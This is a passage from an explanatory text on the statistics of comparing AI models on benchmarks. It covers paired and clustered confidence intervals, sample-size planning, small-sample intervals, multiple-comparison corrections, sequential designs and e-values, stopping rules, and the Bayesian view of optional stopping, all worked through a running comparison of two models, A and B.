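In this example r is 0.73, slightly above the typical range. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, gives that range as 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. If r were 0.5, the margin would be 4.2 points and A's lead would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

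The paired interval from 0.9 to 7.1 excludes zero but contains 3, so the test of the predicted 3-point lead is inconclusive under the registered rule.

Two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant, whether the data are paired or unpaired. The intervals here, 73.9% to 82.1% and 69.7% to 78.3%, overlap, and would stop overlapping only if the lead exceeded the sum of their margins, 4.1 + 4.3 = 8.4 points. The margin for the difference is smaller, 5.9 points unpaired and 3.1 paired, because A's error and B's error are seldom both extreme in opposite directions. Any lead between 3.1 and 8.4 points would therefore give overlapping intervals and a significant paired difference. Intervals that don't overlap do indicate a difference beyond sampling error, as *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) states in a study of Latin texts.

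Pairing works especially well with averaging repeated answers. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once the analysis is paired, randomness in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for significance if the analyst neither pairs nor averages, by 8 points with either method, and by 2 to 4 points with both. Using both helps because pairing removes most of the variation in question difficulty and averaging removes most of the variation in answers.

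A lead can fall within sampling error, as it did when the forecasting platform Metaculus had a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots predict the same events in summer 2026. Each question's score was 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval for the professionals' lead of about −6 to 6.5.

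The professionals scored higher than the bots, as the title of Wilson's post says, but the data give almost no reason to expect them to win again on new questions. The data don't show that the teams are equal either, since a true lead of 5 points either way would fit. The bots' gain since spring, when they trailed by 1.25 points, could also be sampling error (p = 0.784). Their gain since the second quarter of 2025 is larger than sampling error would plausibly explain, because the professionals then led by 20 points, with an interval from about 11 to 29 that lies entirely above the summer interval.

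### Questions that come in groups

So far each question has counted as an independent draw. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage, or vary one problem many times. A model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get all its questions wrong, so five questions about one passage carry less information than five about different passages. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for this:

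SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × S)

To get S, the analyst takes every ordered pair of different questions within the same group, multiplies their deviations from the overall mean score, and adds up the products. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, S is positive and the interval widens. For a paired comparison, the analyst does the same with the differences between A's and B's scores.

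On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, compared with 0.44 when each question counted as independent. On MGSM, which translates 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62. The correction was small on RACE-H, another reading test, where the standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51.

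When the groups are all of size m, a rule from survey sampling can estimate in advance how much the grouping increases the variance. The variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. Suppose A and B's 400 questions came from 80 passages with five questions each, and the score differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.3. The design effect would be 2.2, so the 400 questions would give about as much precision as 180 independent ones. The margin would grow from 3.1 to 4.6 points, and the interval would run from −0.6 to 8.6, which includes zero.

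Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this reasoning on real results from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much one model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, so its coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) fell from 99% to 51%.

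Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups because they estimate the variation between groups from the sample. Resampling whole templates brought coverage back to only 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, resampling whole projects gave 0% coverage when all 40 tasks came from one project, since the sample had no variation between projects. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other data and widened the ordinary interval accordingly. This gave coverage of 93% to 98% on the concentrated sets of mathematics problems and about 95% on the programming tasks.

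That solution suits pre-registration because the estimate can come from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, ten randomly chosen earlier submissions predicted the extra spread for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Individual submissions varied more. A registration should fix the number of both sources and questions, and state how the analysis will group them.

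### How many questions a study needs

A lead is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true lead sits exactly on that line, the measured lead will exceed it only half the time. For 80% power the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. Setting the smallest lead worth detecting, δ, equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

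where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. Miller splits V into ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B. Here ω² is the variance of the difference between the models' average scores on each question, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of their single answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question.

In the A-against-B example, the models disagree on 10% of questions, so V is about 0.10 with pairing. Detecting a 3-point lead takes 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870 questions. Without pairing, V is 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.364, and each model has to answer about 3,200 questions. With 400 questions, the team had a 47% chance of detecting a true 3-point lead with pairing and a 17% chance without it.

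The number of questions needed for a paired comparison depends heavily on how often the models disagree, which the team has to estimate before it has data. If the correlation between A and B were 0.5 instead of 0.73, the team would need about 1,600 questions. Earlier results on similar models are the best guide, and a cautious team would plan for a correlation near the bottom of the range it finds.

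In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example assumes two models whose scores each have variance 1/12 and correlate at 0.5, but incorrectly gives the variance of their difference as 1/9. The correct value is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which gives about 730 questions. The figure of 969 would be right for a correlation of one third. The advice still holds as a rough minimum, because the example also assumes that the answers have no randomness.

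Collecting more answers per question can partly compensate for having few questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the variance corrected, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

Supporting the team's prediction is harder than detecting a lead, because the whole interval must lie above 3 points. δ is then the distance between the true lead and 3 points. If A is 6 points better, about 870 questions again give 80% power. If A is 4 points better, δ is 1 point and the team needs about 7,800. The same calculation applies to refutation, so if the models were equally good, 870 questions would give the team an 80% chance of refuting the prediction. These figures assume that the team analyses the data once, at the planned sample size. Intervals that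 remain valid however often the team checks the results are wider.

### Intervals from few questions

The normal approximation gets worse as the sample shrinks and as the score approaches 0% or 100%. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail.

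Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) miss the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and uses the spread of the results, also did poorly. If all 20 answers in a sample are right, every resample will contain only right answers, so the interval will have zero width.

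They recommend two replacement intervals for a single model's score. The Wilson interval contains the true accuracies under which the observed score would be unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from each candidate accuracy instead of the observed score. The Bayesian interval is based on a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely, which is then updated with the data. After S right answers in n questions, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

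| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 312 of 400 | 73.9% to 82.1% | 73.7% to 81.8% |

The last row shows that the choice of method matters little for model A. Coverage of 92.5% at 100 questions is also tolerable, and it is an average that includes true accuracies near 0 and 1, where the approximation is least accurate. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal formula works with thousands of questions, but they would still replace it because the alternatives take almost no extra work, do no worse on large samples, and spare the researcher from guessing how large is large enough. This argument is especially good for a pre-registration, since the team must choose the method before it knows whether a score will be 78% or 99%.

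In simulations of clustered questions with small samples, a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached its stated coverage, while the ordinary and clustered normal intervals fell short. For paired comparisons, all the non-Bayesian methods that Bowyer and colleagues tried also fell short with small samples. Critics often object to Bayesian intervals because they depend on a starting assumption. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models that were much better or worse than the assumption implied, the Bayesian intervals' coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal formula.

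Arawjo later compared more methods on samples of 15 to 100 questions and disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about paired data. An interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method and ran much faster. It is also easy to calculate, by adding one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of questions, then using the paired formula. For A and B, this gives counts of 29 and 13 out of 402 and an interval of 0.8 to 7.1 points, almost the same as before. Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the Wilson interval for single scores and about avoiding the bootstrap, which fell short of 95% coverage on paired right-or-wrong data even at 100 questions.

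### When nothing goes wrong in n trials

A score of exactly zero is common in safety testing. Suppose a team runs an AI agent 1,000 times and it never deletes a user's files without permission. The normal formula would give a rate of zero with no uncertainty. To get a sensible upper limit, ask how high the true rate p could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

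p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is a one-sided 95% limit, so the method puts the limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. For 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.3%. At a million runs a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 deletions a day.

Claims about rare behaviour need very large samples. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. A smaller study can easily miss a real problem. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will produce no failures. A falsification condition such as "the model deletes files at least once" is weak unless the team also registers how many runs it will do and what failure rate those runs could rule out.

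The 3/n limit also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble actual use. If the behaviour depends mainly on the prompt, running 100 prompts ten times each may be little better than 100 independent runs, which would put the limit closer to 3% than to 0.3%. If users write kinds of prompts that the team never tried, the calculation provides no limit for those prompts.

### Several comparisons at once

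A 5% false positive rate applies to a single comparison. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, an average of 2.25 pairs would still show a significant difference. Because the pairs overlap, false positives tend to occur together, but the chance of at least one is still about 60%. Arawjo gives the example of a developer who tests eight models with five prompts each. That makes 40 combinations and 780 comparisons, of which 39 would be significant on average if all the combinations performed equally well.

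The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, each p-value has to be below 0.05/45, or about 0.0011, and each interval extends 3.26 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. A's lead over B, with a p-value of 0.011, would be significant if it were the study's only comparison. It isn't significant after correcting for 45 pairs, and its interval would run from −1.1 to 9.1 points.

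This correction is stricter than necessary when all the models answer the same questions, because errors in the comparisons then tend to be correlated. The Romano-Wolf procedure estimates this correlation from the data and adjusts the p-values accordingly. It performed well in Arawjo's simulations, though Arawjo recommends it only for at least 30 questions. For intervals, Arawjo uses the Šidák correction, which is very slightly less strict than Bonferroni.

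If the team registers A against B as its single primary comparison before it sees any scores, it can test that pair at the full 5% level and label the other 44 comparisons exploratory.

### The objection that a benchmark is a fixed list

Every interval for A's lead so far treats the questions as a sample. But a published benchmark is a particular list of questions, and the models have answered all of them. On this view, the choice of questions involves no sampling error, and A's lead is 4 points.

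For some claims this is correct. Wang mentions a driving theory test whose questions are public, and specific open problems that people want solved. In both cases only those questions matter, so the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the models' answers, and the team can reduce it as far as it likes by asking the questions repeatedly. The same is true for an auditor who has to certify performance on one item bank.

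Most people who read a benchmark score, including the team comparing A with B, want to draw a conclusion about questions that aren't in the benchmark, so Miller treats the benchmark's questions as draws from a hypothetical, infinite population. Someone who rejects the confidence interval because the set of questions is fixed also has to give up that wider conclusion. They can report that A got 16 more of these 400 questions right than B, but not that A is better at mathematics.

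The objection does expose a weakness in this reply, because most benchmarks are not random samples. Their makers wrote the questions, collected them from examinations or kept the ones that existing models got wrong. The interval accounts for chance in a random draw, but not for bias in how the makers chose. If they favoured puzzles that suit A, another list by the same makers would probably favour A as well, and the interval would not reflect this. It therefore gives the least uncertainty a reader should have about new questions, since even perfectly random selection would have left that much.

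Using an interval built for sampled questions on a fixed list is a safer mistake than the reverse. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* shows that certain intervals of this kind remain valid for the fixed list and are only wider than necessary. An interval that leaves out the variation between questions will be too narrow for a claim about the larger population of questions.

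The A-against-B team avoids much of the dispute because it draws 400 questions at random from a pool named in its registration, and that pool is a real population. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 questions, the models' answers don't vary between runs, and the team makes a claim only about the pool. Since the team has tested 40% of the questions, it can multiply its margin of error by √(1 − 400/1,000), or 0.77, which reduces the margin from 3.1 points to 2.4. If it had used all 1,000, the factor would be zero and the lead would be exact, as objectors argue. The reduction doesn't apply to claims about questions outside the pool.

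## Stopping rules and the cost of looking early

The intervals for A's lead assume that the team analyses its data once, after both models have answered all 400 questions. Suppose the team instead computes the lead after every 80 questions and stops as soon as the lead is significant at the 5% level. If the models are equally good, each of the five looks has a 5% chance of a false positive, and a single false positive ends the study. The team therefore tends to stop when chance has moved the lead unusually far from zero, and it never asks the remaining questions, which would probably have brought the lead closer to zero.

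Five independent tests would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. The true rate for five looks is lower because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones. Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* lists the rate for equally spaced looks, counting a significant lead for either model as a false positive.

| Looks at the data | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
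| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.6% |
| 50 | 32.0% |

Daniël Lakens's textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives a false positive rate of 37.4% for 100 looks and 53.0% for 1,000. With no limit on the number of looks, the rate approaches 100%, because the lead, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data come in and eventually crosses any fixed threshold, including 1.96.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, simulated 10,000 sequences of 200 fair coin flips and tested each sequence for fairness after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips. At least one test was significant in 16.5% of the sequences. This is higher than the 14.2% in the table, probably because the data in consecutive tests overlapped less than it would with equally spaced tests. A method based on e-values, which are measures of evidence that allow for repeated checking, gave a false positive in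 only 3.1% of sequences.

### Fixed samples and planned looks

The simplest remedy is the one the team registered, in which both models answer all 400 questions and nobody computes the lead before then. The ordinary test and interval then keep their stated error rates. Many benchmark comparisons gain little from anything more complicated, because a full run is cheap and takes an afternoon. Stopping early is worth more when each observation is expensive. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that a single task in some agentic benchmarks, where a model works through many steps with tools, can cost hundreds of dollars in computation.

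A fixed sample is awkward if the study ends with a p-value of 0.06. Adding another 100 questions and repeating the significance test would be a second look, like the one that inflated false positives in Simmons and colleagues' simulations.

A group sequential design allows a set number of looks and makes each test stricter, so that the overall chance of a false positive is 5%. The Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial, for example, had five planned analyses. Stuart Pocock's thresholds, one of the two best-known sets, are the same at every look. With five looks, the lead has to exceed 2.41 standard errors, which means a p-value below 0.0158. With ten looks, the p-value has to be below about 0.0107, as Klim McPherson calculated in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

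Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's thresholds start very high and fall with the square root of the number of looks. At look j of five, the lead has to exceed 4.56/√j standard errors. If A and B disagree on about 10% of questions, the two designs require these leads:

| Questions answered | Pocock: standard errors | Pocock: lead in points | O'Brien-Fleming: standard errors | O'Brien-Fleming: lead in points |
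|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.41 | 8.5 | 4.56 | 16.1 |
| 160 | 2.41 | 6.0 | 3.22 | 8.1 |
| 240 | 2.41 | 4.9 | 2.63 | 5.4 |
| 320 | 2.41 | 4.3 | 2.28 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 2.41 | 3.8 | 2.04 | 3.2 |

The O'Brien-Fleming design will almost never stop after 80 questions. Stopping then would require a lead of 16.1 points, or 13 more right answers for A than for B, but the models are expected to disagree on only about eight questions. In exchange, the final threshold is only slightly stricter than the usual 1.96.

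A's final lead of 4 points would pass under either design. The interval at the last look uses the same multiplier as the test, so it would run from 0.8 to 7.2 points with O'Brien-Fleming and from 0.2 to 7.8 with Pocock. A single analysis would give 0.9 to 7.1. All three intervals include 3 points, so the study is still inconclusive about a lead of that size.

Zhang reports that most clinical trials with a monitoring plan use conservative thresholds like O'Brien and Fleming's. One reason is that early data are often unrepresentative, and another is that it is embarrassing to end a trial with a p-value of 0.03 when the plan required 0.016. Early benchmark results can also be unrepresentative if the questions are ordered by subject or difficulty, but putting the questions in random order removes this problem.

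Both designs assume that the looks happen on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this restriction with alpha spending. Researchers using it register how much of the 5% they will have used by the time they have any given fraction of the data. *Sequential Analysis* works through a study that planned its first look at 66 of 198 participants but took it at 76. The threshold at that look rises from 0.0226 to 0.0253, and the later thresholds fall slightly. A team can also use this method if it collects more data than planned. The timing of a look must not depend on the results, so a team that adds one because A has just pulled ahead loses the protection against false positives.

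### Wald's two thresholds

Abraham Wald developed a statistical test that lets researchers check the results after every observation. The US National Defense Research Committee thought the test was useful enough to keep from the enemy, so it first appeared in a restricted report in 1943. Wald could not publish it openly until 1945.

The sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help decide whether A or B is better, so let q be the probability that A is the one that is right on such a question. One hypothesis is that the models are equally good, so q is 0.5. The other might be that q is 0.7, which gives A a 4-point lead if 10% of questions are of this kind. The team tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under the second hypothesis than under the first. Each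 question that only A gets right multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each question that only B gets right multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Let α be the false positive rate the team will accept and β the chance of missing a real lead. The team goes on asking questions while the ratio is between two thresholds:

β/(1 − α) < likelihood ratio < (1 − β)/α

With α at 5% and β at 20%, the thresholds are about 0.21 and 16. The team concludes that A is better if the likelihood ratio reaches 16, and accepts that the models are equal rather than 4 points apart if it falls to 0.21.

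The upper threshold works because every sequence of answers that ends there is at least 16 times as probable if q is 0.7 as if q is 0.5. Together these sequences have a probability of about 80% if q is 0.7, so their probability is at most 80%/16 = 5% if q is 0.5. By the same argument, the lower threshold limits the chance of missing a real lead to 20%, and both limits hold however many times the evaluator looks at the results.

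By Wald's approximations, his test needs an average of about 23 disagreements if q is 0.7 and 15 if q is 0.5, while a fixed sample with the same error rates needs about 37. The real averages are slightly higher because the ratio overshoots the thresholds.

The test can also stop on very little evidence. If B alone got the first four disputed questions right, the ratio would be 0.13 and the study would end. "Accepting" equality in this test means only that the data fit q = 0.5 better than q = 0.7 by a registered margin, and q = 0.6 might fit better than either.

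With independent observations, the test is certain to end eventually. Even at the least favourable value, with q near 0.6, it would take an average of only about 25 disagreements here. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* overstates the problem in saying that the test is bound to continue forever if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses, and offers this as a possible reason it never caught on in medicine. Any one study could still run much longer than the average, and nobody can give a maximum in advance. A team with a limited budget therefore has to add a cap, and a study that reaches the cap is inconclusive.

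### Betting against the null hypothesis

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) explains that Wald's test without its lower threshold is one example of a much broader method, testing with e-values. An e-value measures evidence. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as the winnings from a bet.

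Imagine that the team starts with a stake of 1 and bets on A at every disagreement. It fixes the terms in advance. The stake is multiplied by 1.4 when only A is right and by 0.6 when only B is right, and it doesn't change when the models agree. If A and B are equally good, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the team can't expect to gain. If A is worse, it can expect to lose. On the example's 40 disagreements, 28 for A and 12 for B, the stake becomes

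1.4²⁸ × 0.6¹² ≈ 27

A 5% test requires a stake of 1/0.05 = 20, so the team can reject the hypothesis that A is no better than B.

The threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the study runs. Suppose the team stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. No stopping rule can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average stake on stopping is still at most 1. If the stake reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would bring the average above 1.

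This makes the test anytime-valid, meaning the team can look after every question and stop for any reason, including that it likes the result. Nine disputed questions in a row that only A got right would raise the stake above 20, since 1.4⁹ is about 20.7. The result would stand even if the stake later fell back below 20.

If the stake is only 12 after 400 questions, the team can also continue the study by asking more questions and multiplying the stake as before. A team with a p-value of 0.06 cannot simply add questions and test again, because that would raise its false positive rate.

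The amount the team wins depends heavily on how well the bet suits the true difference.

| Multiplier when only A is right | Multiplier when only B is right | Stake after 28 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | 21 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 27 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

A cautious bet grows the stake too slowly, and a bold one loses nearly all of it over 12 defeats. Multiplying the stake by 1.4 after each win and 0.6 after each loss is the best possible bet for these results, because A won exactly 70% of the disagreements. A team that chose this bet after seeing the 28 wins and 12 losses would be p-hacking, and its final stake of 27 would not be valid evidence.

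The team may change the bet during the study as long as each bet depends only on earlier questions. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses such bets to rank language models. In the A-against-B example, let X be 1 if only A is right and 0 if only B is. The stake after n disagreements is the product of n factors of the form 1 + λ(X − 0.5), where the team chooses λ before each disagreement. The fixed bet above uses λ = 0.8 throughout. A team that doesn't know how large A's lead will be can start with a small λ and raise it if A keeps winning.

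A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. To build one for the share of disagreements that A wins, the team bets against every possible share and keeps those against which its stake is still below 20. If it spreads each stake evenly over all the alternatives, the range after 28 wins and 12 losses for A is 46% to 88%. The Wilson interval, which is valid for a single analysis, is 55% to 82%.

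The confidence sequence contains 50%, even though the earlier bet against equality won. That bet was placed on a single alternative, which turned out to be close to the truth. A stake spread evenly across the alternatives is also placed on leads for B and very large leads for A, so it grows to only 4.8 against 50%.

None of this protects against a badly chosen sample, because the calculation treats the disagreements as independent draws from one population. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) points out that this assumption doesn't directly fit a fixed benchmark on which one model is better at some items and worse at others, or tasks with several dependent steps. If the questions on which A is strongest came first, the stake could pass 20 even though the models were equal over the whole list. The team comparing A with B avoids this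 by drawing its questions at random, but it would have to treat five questions about the same passage as one bet.

### What flexibility costs

To have a 90% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points with a single analysis, the team would need about 1,170 questions if the models disagree on 10% of them. Zhang's factors for five looks give the following figures for the other designs.

| Design | Maximum number of questions | Average number if A's true lead is 3 points |
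|---|---|---|
| Single analysis | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| O'Brien-Fleming, five looks | 1,200 | 870 |
| Pocock, five looks | 1,410 | 790 |

The O'Brien-Fleming design needs at most 3% more questions than a fixed-size test, and it saves a quarter of the questions on average if the lead is real. Pocock's design saves more on average, but the team has to be prepared to run 21% more questions. Neither saves much if the models are equal, because a study that can stop early only for success will then nearly always run to the end.

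Planned looks can also prevent a team from claiming a finding. *Sequential Analysis* gives an example of a study with two looks that ends with an ordinary p-value of 0.048. The threshold at the second look is 0.028, so the researchers can't reject the null hypothesis, though they could have with the same data if they had planned a single analysis.

A method that allows a look at any time is less likely to detect a real effect at a given sample size than a test planned for that size. Patra (2026), in *Making Effective Statistical Inferences*, simulated a trial of a reading app that raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, with a look after every 10 pupils per group. By 400 pupils per group, an e-value method had detected the effect in 48% of trials, compared with 81% for a trial planned for exactly that size. By 1,000 per group, the e-value method had reached 92%. When the app had no effect,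 the e-value method gave false positives in 2.2% of trials, compared with 37.6% for stopping at the first p-value below 0.05.

The fairest comparison for an e-value method is a group sequential design with the same schedule of looks at the data. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) simulated trials with up to 200 patients in each group, 20 looks and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. When the treatment worked, the O'Brien-Fleming group sequential design detected the effect 86% of the time and the e-value method 72%, though both stopped after an average of about 140 patients per group.

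Part of the reason is that the e-value method used less than half of its allowed error rate. It gave false positives in 1.2% of trials, while the O'Brien-Fleming design gave them in exactly 2.5%. Brannath and Fischer show that the two approaches are formally equivalent and differ mainly in this respect. A conventional 5% test is a bet that pays 20 if the test rejects the null hypothesis and nothing if it doesn't. It uses the whole 5%, but if it doesn't reject, the team has nothing left to bet on more data. A team whose stake has grown to 12 can still bet it on more data.

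In the A-against-B example, the stake of 27 corresponds to a p-value of at most 1/27, or 0.037. If the team had fixed the number of disagreements in advance, the exact one-sided p-value for 28 out of 40 would be 0.008. To have an 80% chance of reaching a stake of 20 when q really is 0.7, the team would have to allow for about 55 disagreements instead of 37, which requires roughly 50% more questions. A team that knows in advance when it will check its results should therefore use a group sequential design. E-values are worth the extra data when the team can't know this, for example on a public leaderboard that adds results every day or in a study that other groups may extend.

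### Stopping for reasons other than success

A registration should cover every reason for which data collection might end, since they support different conclusions.

| Reason | Possible rule for A and B | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A's lead crosses a registered threshold | A is better, with the registered false positive rate |
| Futility | The chance of a significant lead falls below 10% | Nothing about which model is better, unless the data also rule out a 3-point lead |
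| Precision | The margin of error falls to 3 points | The lead is known to within 3 points, whoever is ahead |
| Budget | The money set aside has run out | The usual verdict for a fixed sample, with a wider interval |
| Change of model | The provider replaces the version under test | A verdict on the old version only |

Futility means that continuing is unlikely to achieve the study's aim. Sometimes success is already impossible. If A and B are level after 380 of 400 questions, A can finish at most 5 points ahead, but the registered rule requires a lead of about 6 points to support the prediction. Usually the team has to calculate the conditional power, which is the probability of success given the data so far and an assumed true lead. If the models are level after 200 questions, the chance of a significant lead after 400 is about 8% if A's true lead is 3 points, and well under 1% if it is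 zero, as observed. The original prediction may be too optimistic to use as the assumed lead, and the observed lead may be too noisy, so some designs average over a range of plausible values.

Stopping for futility can't create false positives, but it reduces power if the rule is poorly chosen. In simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, unadjusted futility checks lowered the false positive rate below its 5% target and power far below its 80% target. A better method is to divide the acceptable chance of missing a real effect among the looks, as alpha spending does for false positives. *Sequential Analysis* also recommends a non-binding rule, which lets researchers continue after the results cross the futility line. The success thresholds then have to be strict enough to keep the false positive rate within its target even if researchers always ignore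 that line.

The most useful futility rule refutes the prediction. A bet on A never does this, because a stake that has shrunk to nearly nothing shows only that the bet was losing. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) notes that the standard bet, which maximizes growth, has no futility stop by default. *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring for Benchmark-Based Decisions in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (2026) adds one by inverting the likelihood ratio. For A and B, a second stake would be multiplied by 0.5/0.7 each time only A is right and by 0.5/0.3 each time only B is right. If this stake reaches 20, the team can reject the hypothesis that A wins 70% or more of the disagreements, with a 5% error rate.

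Stopping for precision is safer than stopping for success, because the decision to stop does not depend on which model is ahead. If the models disagree on 10% of questions, the margin of error on A's lead would fall to 3 percentage points after about 430 questions. The rule still needs a minimum sample, because if A and B agreed on the first 20 questions, the estimated margin would be zero and the study would stop at once. Pilditch's software cut the planned trials by 57% to 97% in nine test settings. It applies a stricter rule when a model scores below 1%, so that rare successes have more chance to appear.

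Stopping an evaluation because the money ran out is harmless if the results did not affect when it ran out. The team can then analyse its data as if it had planned that sample size. But if the team asks for more funds after seeing a lead of 3 points, and would have stopped at 6, the sample size depends on the results, just as it does when a team looks early and decides whether to continue. To prevent this, whoever controls the money should not see the scores.

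A provider may also change or withdraw a model during a study. Answers from before and after a change come from different systems, so a combined score would not estimate the performance of either. The registration can include a few fixed prompts to repeat every day to check for unannounced changes. As with any validity check, the team should decide whether the answers indicate a change before it looks at which model is ahead.

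### Why early successes look too large

A study that stops early for success can overestimate the effect even when its false positive rate is correct. Suppose A's true lead is 4 points and the team uses the Pocock thresholds. The team can stop after 80 questions only if the measured lead is at least 8.5 points, which happens in about one study in ten. All of those studies report more than twice the true lead. With e-values, the study that stops after nine straight wins for A would estimate that A wins 100% of disagreements.

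*Sequential Analysis* recommends reporting an adjusted estimate where software can calculate one, and the unadjusted estimate for use in later meta-analyses. The exaggeration from stopping early largely cancels out in a meta-analysis of all the studies, because those that stopped early are small and get little weight, while those that ran to the end tend to underestimate the effect slightly. This works only if the studies that ran to the end are published too. A reader who sees a single study that stopped at its first look should trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

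### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Many Bayesians reject the premise of all these corrections. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of q, and update it with the data by Bayes' theorem. The probability of the observed sequence of 28 wins for A and 12 for B is q²⁸(1 − q)¹². If the team's decision to stop depended only on the data it had seen, the stopping rule multiplies this probability by a number that doesn't involve q. That number cancels out in Bayes' theorem, so the conclusion is the same whatever the rule was.

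Classical p-values depend on the stopping rule. For a split of 28 wins to 12, the one-sided p-value is 0.0083 if the team had planned to stop after 40 disagreements and 0.0047 if it had planned to stop after B's twelfth win, because different results count as more extreme under each plan. A Bayesian finds it absurd that the evidence about two models should depend on what the researchers would have done if the answers had been different.

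Frequentists reply that intending to stop at a favourable moment changes how often the procedure misleads people. With a flat prior, for example, a Bayesian 95% interval for A's lead is almost identical to the ordinary confidence interval. A team that stops as soon as this interval excludes zero will report a lead when the models are equal as often as a team that stops at a significant p-value. If it never gives up, it is certain to report one eventually, so the test is not severe in Mayo's terms.

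Bayesians can answer that a flat prior gives no weight to the possibility that the models are exactly equal. If the prior matches how often true leads of each size occur, Bayesian probabilities are correct on average, even with optional stopping. When the team stops and gives A a 95% chance of being better, A will be better 95% of the time. But this is an average over the prior, while frequentists want a guarantee that holds for every true lead, including zero.

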